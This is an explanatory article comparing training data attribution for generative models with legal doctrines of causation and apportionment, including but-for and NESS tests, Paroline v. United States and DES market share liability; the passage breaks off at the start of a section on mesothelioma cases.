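# Attributing model behaviour to individual training contributions in law and machine learning

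## What does it mean to trace a model's behaviour to one contribution?

Generative AI models produce text, images and music after training on very large collections of other people's work. Training data attribution methods score how much each item in such a collection influenced a particular model behaviour. Courts have older tools for the related problem of deciding who caused a result, and who owes what, when thousands of people each contributed a little to it. Both are relevant to disputes over AI because almost any single book, song or web page changes a large model's behaviour very little.

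Services such as Suno and Udio turn a short text prompt into a complete song, and NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) describes how they have unsettled an industry that relied for most of a century on asking permission and paying. In *Computational Copyright*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied a smaller system whose training data they knew. They trained a model that composes in symbols (notes, durations, instruments) on 28,000 pieces drawn from users' unofficial transcriptions of commercial pop songs, then had it compose 500 new ones. Tracing one of those 500 to its sources means working out which of the 28,000 training pieces influenced it, and by how much.

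The model had already learned from other music before this second round of training, which engineers call fine-tuning, so part of any influence on its output comes from works that question leaves out. The definition of a contribution is also open. It can be one item, such as a song or a web page, or a whole body of work from one identifiable source, such as an author's collected novels.

### How a model learns from an example

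A trained model consists of many numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's *Talkin’ ’Bout AI Generation*, a copyright article for lawyers and engineers, describes training as going through the data examples repeatedly and adjusting the parameters at each step to fit the data slightly better.

For a model that composes music, a training example is a sequence of musical events. The model assigns a probability to every event that could come next. The loss is a number that is large if the model gave a low probability to the event that actually came next, and small if it gave a high one. The gradient of the loss shows, for each parameter, whether the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly, and how steeply. The training algorithm changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves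 on to the next examples.

Training does not record what each song contributed to the model. One song may slightly change nearly every parameter, later songs change the same parameters again, and the size of each change depends on all the changes before it. The direct way to find out what a song did is therefore to remove it from the data, run the training again and compare the two models.

### Five claims about one song

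Someone who says that a generated song "comes from" an older one may mean any of five things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| The older song was in the training data | The developer's records, or a search of the dataset |
| The output resembles it | Listeners, or software that compares pieces of music |
| The model memorised it | A close reproduction, plus proof that the song was in the data |
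| Removing it would change the output | Retraining without it, or a good estimate of the result |
| Its owner deserves payment | A statute, a contract or an argument about fairness |

Each claim in this list does not establish the next. A ballad can be in the training data without sounding anything like the dance track that the model composes. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training data, but *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression* (2024) cautions that disclosure and proper attribution are not necessarily equivalent. For example, a published list of 28,000 titles does not show which of them influenced a particular song.

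A model's output can resemble a training example without the model having memorised it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* that a rhythm, a harmony or a way of playing may occur in many tracks in the training data, so likeness to one track does not show that the model drew on it. Copyright lawyers face the same difficulty. Lee and her colleagues note that two pictures of Grand Central Station at midday look alike because they show the same place. Style is a harder case. In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, Liang and Lu (2026) print a paragraph by ChatGPT about a woman and a boy crossing a bridge. Any reader of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* would recognise it as an imitation, although the paragraph does not appear in the novel.

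A model can also memorise an item whose removal would change nothing. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch and collected passages of fifty tokens (words or fragments of words) that a model could finish word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained again. The new model still finished about 40% of them, because near-duplicates and shorter fragments remained in the data and some passages followed patterns as predictable as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the exact-copy experiment with a model of about a billion parameters, and many of the passages it memorised were software licences and other boilerplate. If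 a licence notice heads thousands of files, removing one file leaves all the other copies in the data. The owner of that file could therefore prove that the model memorised its text but fail to prove that the memorisation depended on that copy.

The fourth claim does not depend on the second, either. Deng and colleagues looked for training pieces that did not sound like the generated music but had high attribution scores (the number that an attribution method gives to one training example for one output). After they removed these pieces, which they call "hidden influencers", and retrained the model, it gave the generated music a markedly lower probability. Their data also suggest that some pieces made an output less likely even though they sound similar to it.

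Whether a contributor is owed payment is a separate question. In another experiment, the same team used a model trained on performances from a piano competition, mostly of music from the seventeenth to the early twentieth century. Removing a seventeenth-century composition might well change what that model plays, but the composition is long out of copyright, although the pianist may have a claim to the performance. A living songwriter who sold a licence for a flat fee has already received the agreed price. Money can also be due where nobody has traced any output. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites legal scholars who would have AI providers make a general payment for training on copyrighted works, or a lump sum based on revenue. The $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* also centred on the use of pirated books rather than on traced outputs.

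### One counterfactual, two settings

The fourth claim is the causal one, and lawyers and machine-learning researchers define it in nearly the same way.

Under the but-for test used in law, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employment discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court described the test as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The court's example is a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. If either driver had not made their mistake, the cars would not have collided, so both mistakes are but-for causes. The test identifies both causes but does not rank them or measure how much each contributed.

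Researchers use the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in a model's behaviour if its developer retrained it without one example. For a generated song, Deng and colleagues measure behaviour by the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that song:

effect of one piece = log-probability under the model trained on everything − log-probability under the model trained on everything except that piece

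Suppose a generated song has a log-probability of −1,200 when the model is trained on all 28,000 pieces and −1,203 when one ballad is left out. The ballad's effect is 3, so including it made the song about twenty times more likely. Deng and colleagues also prove that, for a model composing one event at a time, the effect on a passage equals the sum of the effects on its events. If the song has a thousand events, an effect of 3 is an average of roughly 0.3% in the probability of each, so the ballad can look decisive for the whole song even though its effect on any single note looks negligible.

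The example also shows how the two definitions differ. The but-for test gives a yes-or-no answer about something that happened once. The leave-one-out effect is a matter of degree and can be negative, and researchers can in principle measure it by retraining the model. It has to be a matter of degree because a model picks each event in a song partly at random. A particular song of a thousand events had almost no chance of coming out exactly as it did, with or without the ballad, so the ballad could only change the odds.

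Liang and Lu try to apply the yes-or-no form to AI. They propose that an output should infringe on a work if it could not have been generated without that work in the training data. Under this rule, the McCarthy imitation would infringe if it depended on his book, but a close lookalike would not if the model could have generated it without the work it resembles. The rule is hard to apply because models of the kind Deng and colleagues studied give practically every possible sequence some probability. A court would have to decide how low that probability must be before the model "could not" have generated the output. A song might not infringe on a ballad in the training data even if the ballad made the song twenty times more likely.

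Under both forms of the question, the link between an output and any single contribution also tends to weaken as the training data grow. Liang and Lu prove that if highly unusual works are rare enough, the share of possible outputs that depend on no single work approaches one as the collection expands. If unusual works keep turning up, some outputs may continue to depend on one of them however large the collection becomes. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) similarly reports that the larger the training set, the less a generated sample changed when training data were removed. Extrapolated to a hundred million examples, the change would be almost imperceptible. If the but-for test is applied to each contributor separately, it could therefore exclude nearly all of them as causes, even though the model could not exist without their combined work. Courts have faced this outcome before and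 have made exceptions to the test because of it.

An exact answer for Deng's model would take 28,000 retrainings, and even then the result would be uncertain because training involves chance. Han and colleagues note that the measured effect of removing one item varies from one retraining run to the next. They also point out that a few training items rank as most influential for almost every output, as several earlier studies had found. Such an item matters to the model as a whole and may have no special connection with the song in question. "The model's behaviour" therefore needs a stated scope, which could be one output, a group of similar outputs or everything the model does.

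### Payment, accountability and removal

People want attribution for different purposes, and the parties change places from one to the next.

In a dispute over payment, the contributors are the claimants and the developer would pay. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) places publishers and platforms between the two, each with an interest in its own cut, and readers or users at the far end. These roles can overlap, as with writers who want payment for their books and illustrate them with generated art. Creators also differ in what they want. A blanket licence may satisfy someone who mainly wants income, but someone building a reputation needs to be credited by name. Deng and colleagues focus on income, and would base royalties on a training piece's contribution to a generated song multiplied by how much people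 use that song.

Contributors' claims against a model's developer resemble mass-harm litigation with the positions reversed. When many factories discharge waste into one river, the court divides one victim's loss among many wrongdoers. When songwriters claim against a music service, many contributors seek shares of one developer's gain. Each songwriter wants her share to look large, whereas a factory wants its share to look small, so the parties have opposite incentives to influence any measurement. The total is also harder to fix in the songwriters' case. Evidence can establish the size of an injured person's loss, but before anyone divides a developer's revenue among songwriters, someone has to determine how much of it came from the songs and how much from the engineering. A strict but-for test would protect each polluter at the victim's expense in the river case, but would let the developer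 keep everything in the songwriters' case.

A person harmed by a model's output may have several possible defendants. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a case in which one company supplies training data, a second trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it, and a user then causes harm. It argues that each party's causal share is difficult to prove under existing doctrine. There is little basis for blaming most contributors. In copyright, Lee and her co-authors place the creators of non-infringing works several steps away from any infringing use, although they think a person who knowingly supplies data to a model meant for blatant infringement might be liable even if the data itself does not infringe.

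Apart from such knowing help, a contributor resembles a legal wrongdoer only when the data itself causes the harm. *DATE-LM* (2025), a set of tests for attribution methods, contains a mild example. It includes training examples altered to say that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, came from Canada, and these taught the model to answer "Canada". Here the leave-one-out question is close to the ordinary legal one, since somebody introduced a falsehood and a false answer followed. If the falsehood had been about a drug dose, the supplier of the data would look much like a defendant.

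Removal changes the model and involves no payment. An author may ask for it as a remedy for infringement, or a developer may want it to fix a fault. *DATE-LM* deleted the ten highest-scoring examples for each altered fact and retrained the model, which made the false answers rarer than deleting ten examples picked by simpler search methods. Removal requires a nearly complete list of sources, and percentage shares are of little use. A royalty scheme can miss a minor source with little harm, but a removal that misses one may achieve nothing. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) explains that completeness is hard to guarantee because other copies of an author's work may remain in the data, along with other people's derivative works, which may be lawful and still influence what the model produces.

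## When does the law treat a tiny contribution as a cause?

The but-for test works when a harm needed every one of its causes, as in a collision between a driver who ran a red light and a driver who failed to signal. It fails when the harm was what lawyers call overdetermined, meaning that its causes were more than enough to produce it. In *Anderson*, a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire for which a railway was responsible merged with another fire of unknown origin, and the two burned the plaintiff's property. The other fire would have burned it anyway, so the railway's fire was not a but-for cause, but the court still held the railway liable. According to *Judicial Opinions* (2022), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, the case has stood for generations for the rule that a wrongdoer can be liable even if another cause would have done the same damage.

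Robertson (2009), in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, describes a stranger failure. A company in Alabama rented out a car with no brakes, and the customer ran into someone without pressing the brake pedal. Working brakes would not have helped because the customer did not try to use them, and pressing the pedal would not have helped because the car had no brakes. Under the Alabama court's 1928 reasoning, neither the company nor the customer had caused the accident.

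In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), twenty-six mill owners in New York each discharged a "merely nominal" amount of waste into the same creek, and together they left it stinking and useless. No single mill's waste made a noticeable difference, so no owner's discharge was a but-for cause of the harm. The judge held the owners liable by treating them as if they had acted together. Each knew what the others were doing and what the combined waste would do to the creek, and the judge was willing to infer a common design "if necessary, in order to get at them".

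### Causes that would each have been enough

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, tries to organize such rulings in its Restatements, summaries of judge-made law that courts may follow or ignore. Its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* covers civil wrongs for which a victim can sue. Section 26 makes the but-for test the ordinary standard, and an act need only be one of the but-for causes of a harm. Section 27 adds an exception for "multiple sufficient causes": if several acts would each have been a but-for cause in the absence of the others, each counts as a cause. This exception covers the two fires, but read on its own it does not cover the mills, since no mill could have ruined the creek alone.

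Earlier Restatements handled the two fires with the phrase "substantial factor". Robertson reads the old rule as applying only when the defendant's act was enough to cause the harm alone, the competing cause was also enough, and the two were roughly equal in size. Judges often forgot these conditions and used the phrase whenever several causes made a case difficult. The third Restatement dropped the phrase. Garmisa (2021) reported that the highest court of Massachusetts found the reasons for dropping it persuasive and returned to the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

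California kept the phrase "substantial factor" and applied it to small contributions. In *Rutherford*, an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court allowed a plaintiff to show that many separate exposures had each been a substantial factor in his risk of disease. The jury assigned the defendant 1.2% of the fault, and the court upheld that figure, according to California Business Lawyer & Corporate Lawyer's *430. Causation*, a law firm's annotated copy of a state jury instruction. The same notes warn against telling jurors that a trivial force is never a substantial factor, because this could confuse them when they allocate very small shares of fault.

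### Three people and a car

The Institute addresses cases like the mills in comment f to section 27. Three people independently lean on a parked car at the same moment, and it rolls off a cliff. No one person's push was enough to move the car, but any two together would have been. Under comment f, each person is a cause. None would be a cause under the but-for test, because the other two would have moved the car anyway. The exception for multiple sufficient causes does not apply either, because no one's push was sufficient alone.

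The reasoning behind the comment is known as the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Keren-Paz and Wright (2018) set it out at length in *Liability for Mass Sexual Abuse*; Wright is the legal scholar most closely associated with it. The conditions present when the car went over included pushes by three people, whom we can call Ann, Ben and Carl, as well as the slope and the lack of a guard rail. Ann's push, Ben's push, the slope and the missing rail were together enough to send the car over. Ben's push alone would not have moved the car, so Ann's push was necessary to that set, which makes her a cause. Carl's push does not change this, because it is not in the set. The same reasoning with other pairs shows that Ben and Carl are also causes. The lawyer is still applying a but-for test, but to only some of the conditions that were present.

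Robertson applies the method to the creek. If it took twenty of the twenty-six mills to ruin it, each mill was necessary to any group of twenty that included it. Every owner is therefore a cause, and a judge doesn't have to imagine that the owners conspired.

An older repair, aggregate causation, looks similar but gives different results. In its simplest form, found in *Prosser and Keeton*, a leading treatise on torts, each member of a group is a cause if the group's combined conduct was a but-for cause of the harm but no member's conduct was a but-for cause on its own. Keren-Paz and Wright object that this counts people as causes even if they had nothing to do with the result. Suppose a fourth person stood beside the car and whistled. The car would not have fallen without the combined conduct of the four, and none of them was individually a but-for cause, so the whistler counts as a cause.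 Under the NESS test he does not, because his whistling was not a necessary part of any set of conditions sufficient for the fall.

Robertson also objects to the NESS test. When he wrote in 2009, he had found no judicial decision that used causal sets, and he thought the method nearly boundless because nothing limits how a lawyer may build a set. In his example, taken from a Restatement draft, seven people each supply 25% of the force needed to move the car, and an eighth, whom he calls Harriet, supplies 2.5%. Any four of the seven are enough without her. Harriet is necessary only in a set that combines three full pushes, hers, and part of a fourth person's. Wright has since reformulated the test to avoid this splitting. In his version, each push is a cause because it was part of the force that met the amount required by the laws of nature. This version is tidier, but it makes it even easier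 for a very small push to count as a cause.

### Contributions too small to count

In Robertson's version, seven people each supply 33% of the necessary force and Harriet supplies 1%. Three of the others together supply 99%, and Harriet brings the total to exactly 100%, so she is necessary to that set and is a cause under section 27 of the Restatement. Hardly anyone would want to make her pay for the car, so section 36 excuses a person whose negligence made only a trivial contribution to a set of causes.

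Robertson thinks Section 36 reaches the right result for the wrong reason. It treats Harriet as a cause, then excuses her from liability on grounds of fairness and administrative cost. He points out that judges in the older cases on trivial contributions gave a simpler reason. In 1918, for example, an Ohio court held that the defendant's conduct "had nothing to do with the damage". Robertson would return to the conditions of the old substantial-factor rule, under which Harriet is not a cause.

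Going back to the old conditions would also clear all twenty-six mills, unless the judge pretended that the owners acted together. The two newer sections, however, can separate the mills from Harriet. Section 36 applies to a contribution that "pales by comparison" with the others in its set, so triviality is relative. The section covers Harriet, who pushed one thirty-third as hard as anyone else, but not a mill that discharged about as much as its neighbours, however little that was.

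### Paroline v. United States

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Paroline v. United States* (2014) dealt with a contribution far smaller than that of one mill among twenty-six. Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing between 150 and 300 images of child sexual abuse. Two of them showed a victim called Amy in the case, who had learned at seventeen that people were trading pictures of her online. A federal statute required judges to order restitution, which is compensation imposed as part of a criminal sentence, for "the full amount of the victim's losses". Amy asked Paroline for close to $3.4 million, of which nearly $3 million was for lost income and about $500,000 for treatment and counselling.

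Those were her losses from the entire trade in the images, which involved thousands of people. Keren-Paz and Wright report that by July 2009, pictures of her had turned up in the evidence of more than 3,200 American criminal cases. Both sides agreed that she did not know who Paroline was. The trial judge awarded her nothing because the Government could not prove which losses would have been avoided without Paroline's offence, but the appeals court held him liable for all her losses.

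Justice Kennedy, writing for a majority of five, agreed with the trial judge that but-for causation was impossible to show. Without Paroline, thousands of others would still have viewed the images. Kennedy accepted that Amy's trauma would probably have been less if only ten people had seen them, but nobody could show that one fewer viewer would have changed anything.

The rule about the two fires did not help Amy, because possessing two images could not have caused all her losses by itself. She and the Government relied instead on *Prosser and Keeton* and on the example of the three people with the car. Kennedy called these tests "a kind of legal fiction", but he thought the principles behind them were sound. He reasoned that it would be absurd to let someone hurt by one wrongdoer recover but not someone hurt by many, perhaps more badly.

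Kennedy would not use the fiction to hold Paroline liable for the full loss. Paroline would then have borne the consequences of what thousands of strangers did, with no clear legal way to make them reimburse him. Citing section 36, Kennedy added that Paroline's part was very minor compared with that of the distributors and the original producer. Because restitution is partly a punishment, an order for millions of dollars might even have violated the constitutional ban on excessive fines. Kennedy also rejected an award of nothing. Congress had made restitution mandatory, and a rule that excused every possessor of widely circulated images would defeat that requirement and suggest to offenders that their crime had no victim. He also noted that the Restatement's drafters thought it "obviously untenable" to say that none of two dozen small contributions was a cause.

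The majority therefore told trial judges to order an amount that fits "the defendant's relative role in the causal process" behind the victim's losses. The amount should be neither severe nor token. A judge may start with the total loss from the trade and then consider how many other people were involved, including past defendants who contributed to the loss, future offenders likely to be convicted, and everyone else, most of whom will never face a court. The judge may also look at what this defendant did, including how many images of the victim he had, whether he copied or distributed them, and whether he had any link to their production. Kennedy declined to "prescribe a precise algorithm" for combining these factors. He called them "rough guideposts" and warned against turning them into a rigid formula, especially one that produced trivial awards.

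### Nothing, or everything

Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Scalia and Thomas, would have awarded Amy nothing. He thought she deserved restitution and that Congress had meant her to have it. But the statute required the Government to prove how much of her loss resulted from the defendant's own offence, and nobody had offered a plausible way to do that. Even if aggregate causation made Paroline a cause, Roberts argued, it did not determine how much he owed. Trial judges had already tried to set amounts, and their awards ranged from $50 to $530,000 in cases with no material difference between them. Roberts wrote that "arbitrary is not good enough for the criminal law", and argued that a judge could not sensibly pick the median or the mean of such figures.

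Roberts also criticised the majority's list of factors. He argued that the size of Paroline's part depends only on how many people were involved, not on how many are convicted. Amy's own lawyers had put Paroline's share at one in 71,000, or $47. The majority had ruled out trivial awards, but Roberts could not see how a fair estimate of Paroline's contribution could be more than trivial.

This is a strong objection, because the number of likely convictions does not measure how much harm one man did. It helps a judge work out how much each paying defendant must contribute if the victim is ever to recover her losses. If a thousand offenders could be expected to pay, equal shares of Amy's claim would be $3,400 each. That may be a sensible way to set an award, but the aim is then to recover the victim's losses rather than to measure each offender's causal role.

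Justice Sotomayor, dissenting alone, would have made Paroline liable for the whole $3.4 million. She read the statute's words "full amount" in light of settled tort law, under which wrongdoers who together produce one indivisible harm are each liable for all of it. Amy's harm was indivisible because it makes no sense to say that Paroline's offence made Amy need five extra minutes of therapy. Sotomayor thought Congress had placed the risk that some offenders will never pay on the other offenders, not on the child they had harmed. She thought it perverse to deny recovery because there were too many offenders.

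She also answered the charge of unfairness by saying that a judge could order the full sum and spread out the payments. Amy's expert expected the losses to arise over sixty years, at about $56,000 a year, so a wealthy defendant could pay on that schedule while payments from other offenders reduced his burden. There is some support for this in what Amy actually collected. Keren-Paz and Wright note that by the time of the decision she had won restitution in about 180 cases and recovered roughly 40% of her losses, with more than three-quarters of that money coming from a single offender.

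Keren-Paz and Wright think that Kennedy and Roberts both went wrong earlier in their reasoning. In their view, Amy's distress at any moment was one state of mind to which every viewer had contributed, so there was no separate portion caused by Paroline that better evidence could have revealed. They hold that he was in fact a cause of the whole loss, not just by legal fiction, and that how much of it he should pay is a question of fairness. They consider full liability and strictly proportionate liability equally unsuitable for viewers of such images, and propose an equitable allocation that takes account of the victim's need for full and timely compensation.

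### Congress sets a minimum

Roberts had wanted to give Congress a chance to repair the statute, and Congress amended it four years later. In the *Amy, Vicky, and Andy Child Pornography Victim Assistance Act of 2018*, Congress declared its intent that victims be compensated for the harm by "every perpetrator who contributes to their anguish", and called this an aggregate causation standard. For trafficking offences, which include possession, a judge must now determine the victim's full losses from all trafficking in images of her. The judge then orders an amount that reflects what the *Paroline* majority called the defendant's relative role, but never less than $3,000. Once the victim has recovered her full losses, the remaining defendants owe her nothing further.

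The $3,000 minimum is more than sixty times the $47 that Amy would have received from each defendant under strict proportion. At that minimum, about 1,130 defendants would cover a claim of $3.4 million, a small fraction of the 71,000 people her lawyers had in mind. An earlier version of the bill also capped each award at 1% of the victim's losses, according to BillTrack50's *S2152*, which would have been $34,000 in a case like Amy's. The enacted text has no such cap.

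A victim may instead choose a single fixed payment, set at $35,000 for the first year and adjusted for inflation after that. The judge only has to find that she is a victim of the convicted defendant. The money comes from a public reserve, so nobody has to work out a defendant's share before she is paid. The reserve receives special assessments on offenders of up to $17,000 for possession and more for graver crimes. A victim can take the payment only once, and cannot take it if she has already collected more than that amount in restitution. If she later seeks restitution, the judge deducts the payment from her losses. These provisions remain in *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, which lists no amendment to the restitution section after 2018.

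### Being a cause and bearing a share

The parties in *Paroline* disagreed less about causation than the three opinions suggest. According to the Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the United States*, Amy and the Government both argued that a possessor was a cause in fact of her harms under aggregate causation, but they disagreed about how much he owed. The 2018 Act sets a broad standard for who counts as a cause and decides separately what each defendant owes, subject to a minimum.

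The Restatements now similarly separate the question of causation from the sharing of liability. In *Anderson*, the railway paid the full damages once the court had found it a cause. Sebok explains in *Damages* that section 27 settles only whether such a defendant is a cause and leaves the sharing of liability to a later Restatement on remedies. Under section 12 of that later Restatement, two wrongdoers whose acts were each sufficient to cause the harm are liable for "all or part" of the damages.

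The same distinction applies to training data. Suppose a model memorises a software licence that appears five thousand times in its data, when a hundred copies would have been enough. The leave-one-out effect of any one copy is zero. Yet each copy is a necessary member of a set of one hundred that would have been enough, so each is a cause under the NESS test. An effect of zero therefore shows that a contribution was not needed, but not that it played no part. Courts may not extend this reasoning to contributors who want payment. Judges relaxed the but-for test so that injured people would not go without a remedy, and a songwriter asking for a share of a developer's revenue would need a different reason.

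A finding of causation also does not include a percentage. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) describes a measure that Halpern and Hana Chockler devised to quantify a contribution's degree of responsibility. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on this contribution alone. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so each of those six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is one-sixth.

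The measure reflects the intuition that a contributor matters less when there are more contributors than necessary. Its degrees are not shares of the damages, because they need not add up to 1. In the 6–5 election, the degrees of the six winning voters add up to 6. If twenty of the twenty-six mills were enough to ruin the creek, six others would have to stop before the damage depended on any one of them, which gives each mill a degree of one-seventh. A court that charged each owner one-seventh of the loss would collect nearly four times what the plaintiff had lost.

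## How does the law divide a loss that cannot be traced?

A judge who finds twenty-six mill owners liable for ruining a creek still has to decide how much each pays. If nobody can trace each mill's share of the damage, the judge needs another basis for dividing the loss. Courts and legislatures have used sales, years of exposure and tonnes of emissions.

Traditionally, the law let the victim be paid first and divided the loss among the wrongdoers later. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any one wrongdoer, who may then claim contributions from the others. Under several liability, each wrongdoer owes the victim only its own share. If every wrongdoer is solvent and within the court's reach, each ends up paying its own share under either rule. If one has gone bankrupt or disappeared, the others must cover its share under joint and several liability,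 but the victim loses that share under several liability. Several liability also requires the court to measure everyone's share before it can make an award, so a measurement error can reduce what the victim receives.

### Two hunters and two hundred drug companies

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters negligently fired towards a third man, and one shot hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell who had fired it. Each hunter was only 50% likely to have done so, so the injured man could not prove that either one probably had. The court required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the shot. Neither could, so the court held both liable for the whole loss.

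The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned a much larger group. From the 1940s until 1971, drug companies sold DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer years later in the daughters of women who took it. Judith Sindell, who developed a malignant bladder tumour, sued for $1 million in compensation but could not identify the company that had made her mother's pills. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and pharmacists often filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had in stock. The *Summers* rule did not fit because only five companies were before the court on appeal, and the one that made the pills might not have been among them.

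The court voted four to three to create a rule later called market share liability. Sindell had to sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken. Each maker would then owe a fraction of her damages equal to its share of that market, unless it proved it could not have made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

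The argument for this rule depends on adding up many cases. Suppose 1,000 women each lose $1 million, and one company made 10% of the DES. If every pill carried the same risk, that company injured about 100 of the women and caused about $100 million in losses. Under the ordinary standard of proof it pays nothing, because in each case the odds are nine to one that another company made the pills. Under market share liability it pays each woman $100,000, which is the wrong amount in every individual case but adds up to $100 million, about the same as the losses it caused.

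Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company could have to pay in an individual case even though it was "much more likely than not that it played no role whatever". He also complained that the majority never said how large a substantial share had to be. His first objection describes the rule correctly, and the majority's reply holds only for a company's total liability across all cases. That total is right only if victims generally sue and other courts use the same rule.

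Market shares proved hard to measure. The New York Court of Appeals' *Hymowitz v Eli Lilly Co* (1989) recounts years of litigation in California over them, in which the parties tried smaller areas before settling on national figures. With nearly 500 DES cases pending and about 300 manufacturers to consider, the New York court adopted national shares from the start. It also refused to let a manufacturer escape liability by proving that it had not made a particular plaintiff's pills, because in its view a company that happened to sell a distinctive pill was no less to blame for marketing the drug.

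New York's shares, unlike California's, measure blame. The New York Court of Appeals divided the damages according to the risk each company had created for the public at large, and it accepted that national shares would not match the injuries each company had caused in New York.

### One million dollars under three rules

*Sindell* left open who should bear the share of a company that was missing or bankrupt. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California held that the victim should. It made liability several only, so each company owed just its own share, and it declined to increase the shares of the companies in court to give the victim full recovery. The court reasoned that joint liability would make the amount a company owed depend on its ability to pay rather than on the likelihood that it had caused the injury.

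Washington State's courts instead start by presuming that the makers in court had equal market shares adding up to 100%. A maker can reduce its share by proving that it sold less, and the difference falls to any makers that cannot prove their shares.

Suppose four companies, A, B, C and D, made all the DES that could have caused a $1 million loss, and B is bankrupt. For the Washington column, suppose also that C and D can prove their shares from old sales ledgers, but nobody can prove the shares of A or B. In the joint and several column, the solvent companies split B's share in proportion to their own.

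| Company and true market share | Joint and several liability | California's rule | Washington's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 60% | $750,000 | $600,000 | $800,000 |
| B, 20%, bankrupt | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| C, 15% | $187,500 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| D, 5% | $62,500 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Victim receives | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |

The rules differ over who bears B's missing $200,000. Under joint and several liability, all the solvent companies share it. In California the victim bears it, and in Washington the company with the worst records does. The first column also leaves out the risk that the victim could have collected the full $1 million from D, which would then have had to recover $937,500 from A and C.

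### When products are not interchangeable

Market share liability assumes that the companies' products are equally dangerous. Courts call such products fungible, or interchangeable. According to *Beyond Market Share Liability* (Rostron, 2004), courts have insisted on fungibility so strictly that the rule has applied to very few products.

A lead paint case tested the requirement. Dominique Skipworth, a small child in Philadelphia, went into hospital three times with lead poisoning while living in a house built around 1870. She could not identify who had made the lead pigment in the house's paint or when it was applied, so she sued nearly all the companies that had made such pigment since the house was built. In *Skipworth by Williams v. Lead Industries Ass'n, Inc* (1997), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court refused to apply market share liability, which it thought would distort liability so badly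 that the results would be arbitrary.

Casebriefs' *Skipworth v. Lead Industries Association* summarises the court's two reasons. A pregnancy limits the relevant period in a DES case to nine months, but the paint could have been applied at any time in more than a century. Companies had entered and left the market during that time, so some would have to pay for paint they could not have supplied. The pigments also differed in formula, lead content and how readily the body absorbed the lead, so a company whose lead was harder to absorb would have done less damage than its sales suggested.

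Wisconsin's highest court reached the opposite result in *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005, reproduced by FindLaw). Wisconsin already had its own version of the DES rule, under which a jury divides the damages by weighing each company's conduct as well as its sales. The court extended that rule to white lead pigment, although manufacturers had used three different formulas. It relied on a toxicologist's opinion that the differences did not affect how harmful the lead was. The two courts therefore disagreed partly about a fact, though the Wisconsin judges had to view the evidence in the plaintiff's favour because the case had not gone to trial. The state's legislature later limited the rule to products made in "chemically and physically identical" forms, according to Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin’s “Risk-Contribution” Theory*.

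The Wisconsin judges borrowed three meanings of "fungible" from Rostron. Products can be fungible because they do the same job, because they are impossible to tell apart, or because they carry the same risk. These meanings are also useful for thinking about training data.

Training documents may be interchangeable in the first sense, because a developer who needs a great deal of ordinary English can often use one web page in place of another. They usually aren't interchangeable in the second sense, because a developer who has kept the data can look up which site each page came from. If the developer has a record of everything in the training set, the problem in *Skipworth* of companies entering and leaving the market also disappears.

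The third sense matters most for a fair division, and training documents are not interchangeable in that sense. Some influence almost every output of a model, while others have little effect on any. Exact copies of a software licence are nearly interchangeable, but a novel and a page of boilerplate are not.

Counting words instead of documents would not solve this, because neither unit measures how much the writing influenced the model. DES damages could be divided fairly by milligram because, as the Wisconsin court noted, every milligram carried the same risk, but the risk from a pill depended on its dose. For text, the choice of unit changes the shares without making them fair. A novelist with one book of 100,000 words and a blogger with 200 posts of 500 words would have equal shares by word count, but the blogger's share would be 200 times the novelist's by document count.

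The missing information is also different. In *Sindell*, one company's pills had presumably caused the whole injury, but nobody knew which company's. With a model, many contributors may have influenced the same output. The developer may know who they all are but not how much influence each one had. Dividing liability by the quantity of data each contributed would give the right totals over many outputs only if influence were, on average, proportional to quantity. Rostron argues for extending proportional liability to products that are not interchangeable. A court could do this by weighting each company's sales by how dangerous its product was. For training data, the weights would have to come from an attribution method.

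### Years of exposure

English judges faced a similar problem with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that is usually, and possibly always, caused by asbestos. A single fibre may be enough to cause it, so a worker who breathed asbestos at several workplaces cannot prove which employer's dust caused the disease. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed such workers to sue any employer that had wrongfully exposed them. It was enough that the employer had materially increased the risk of the disease.

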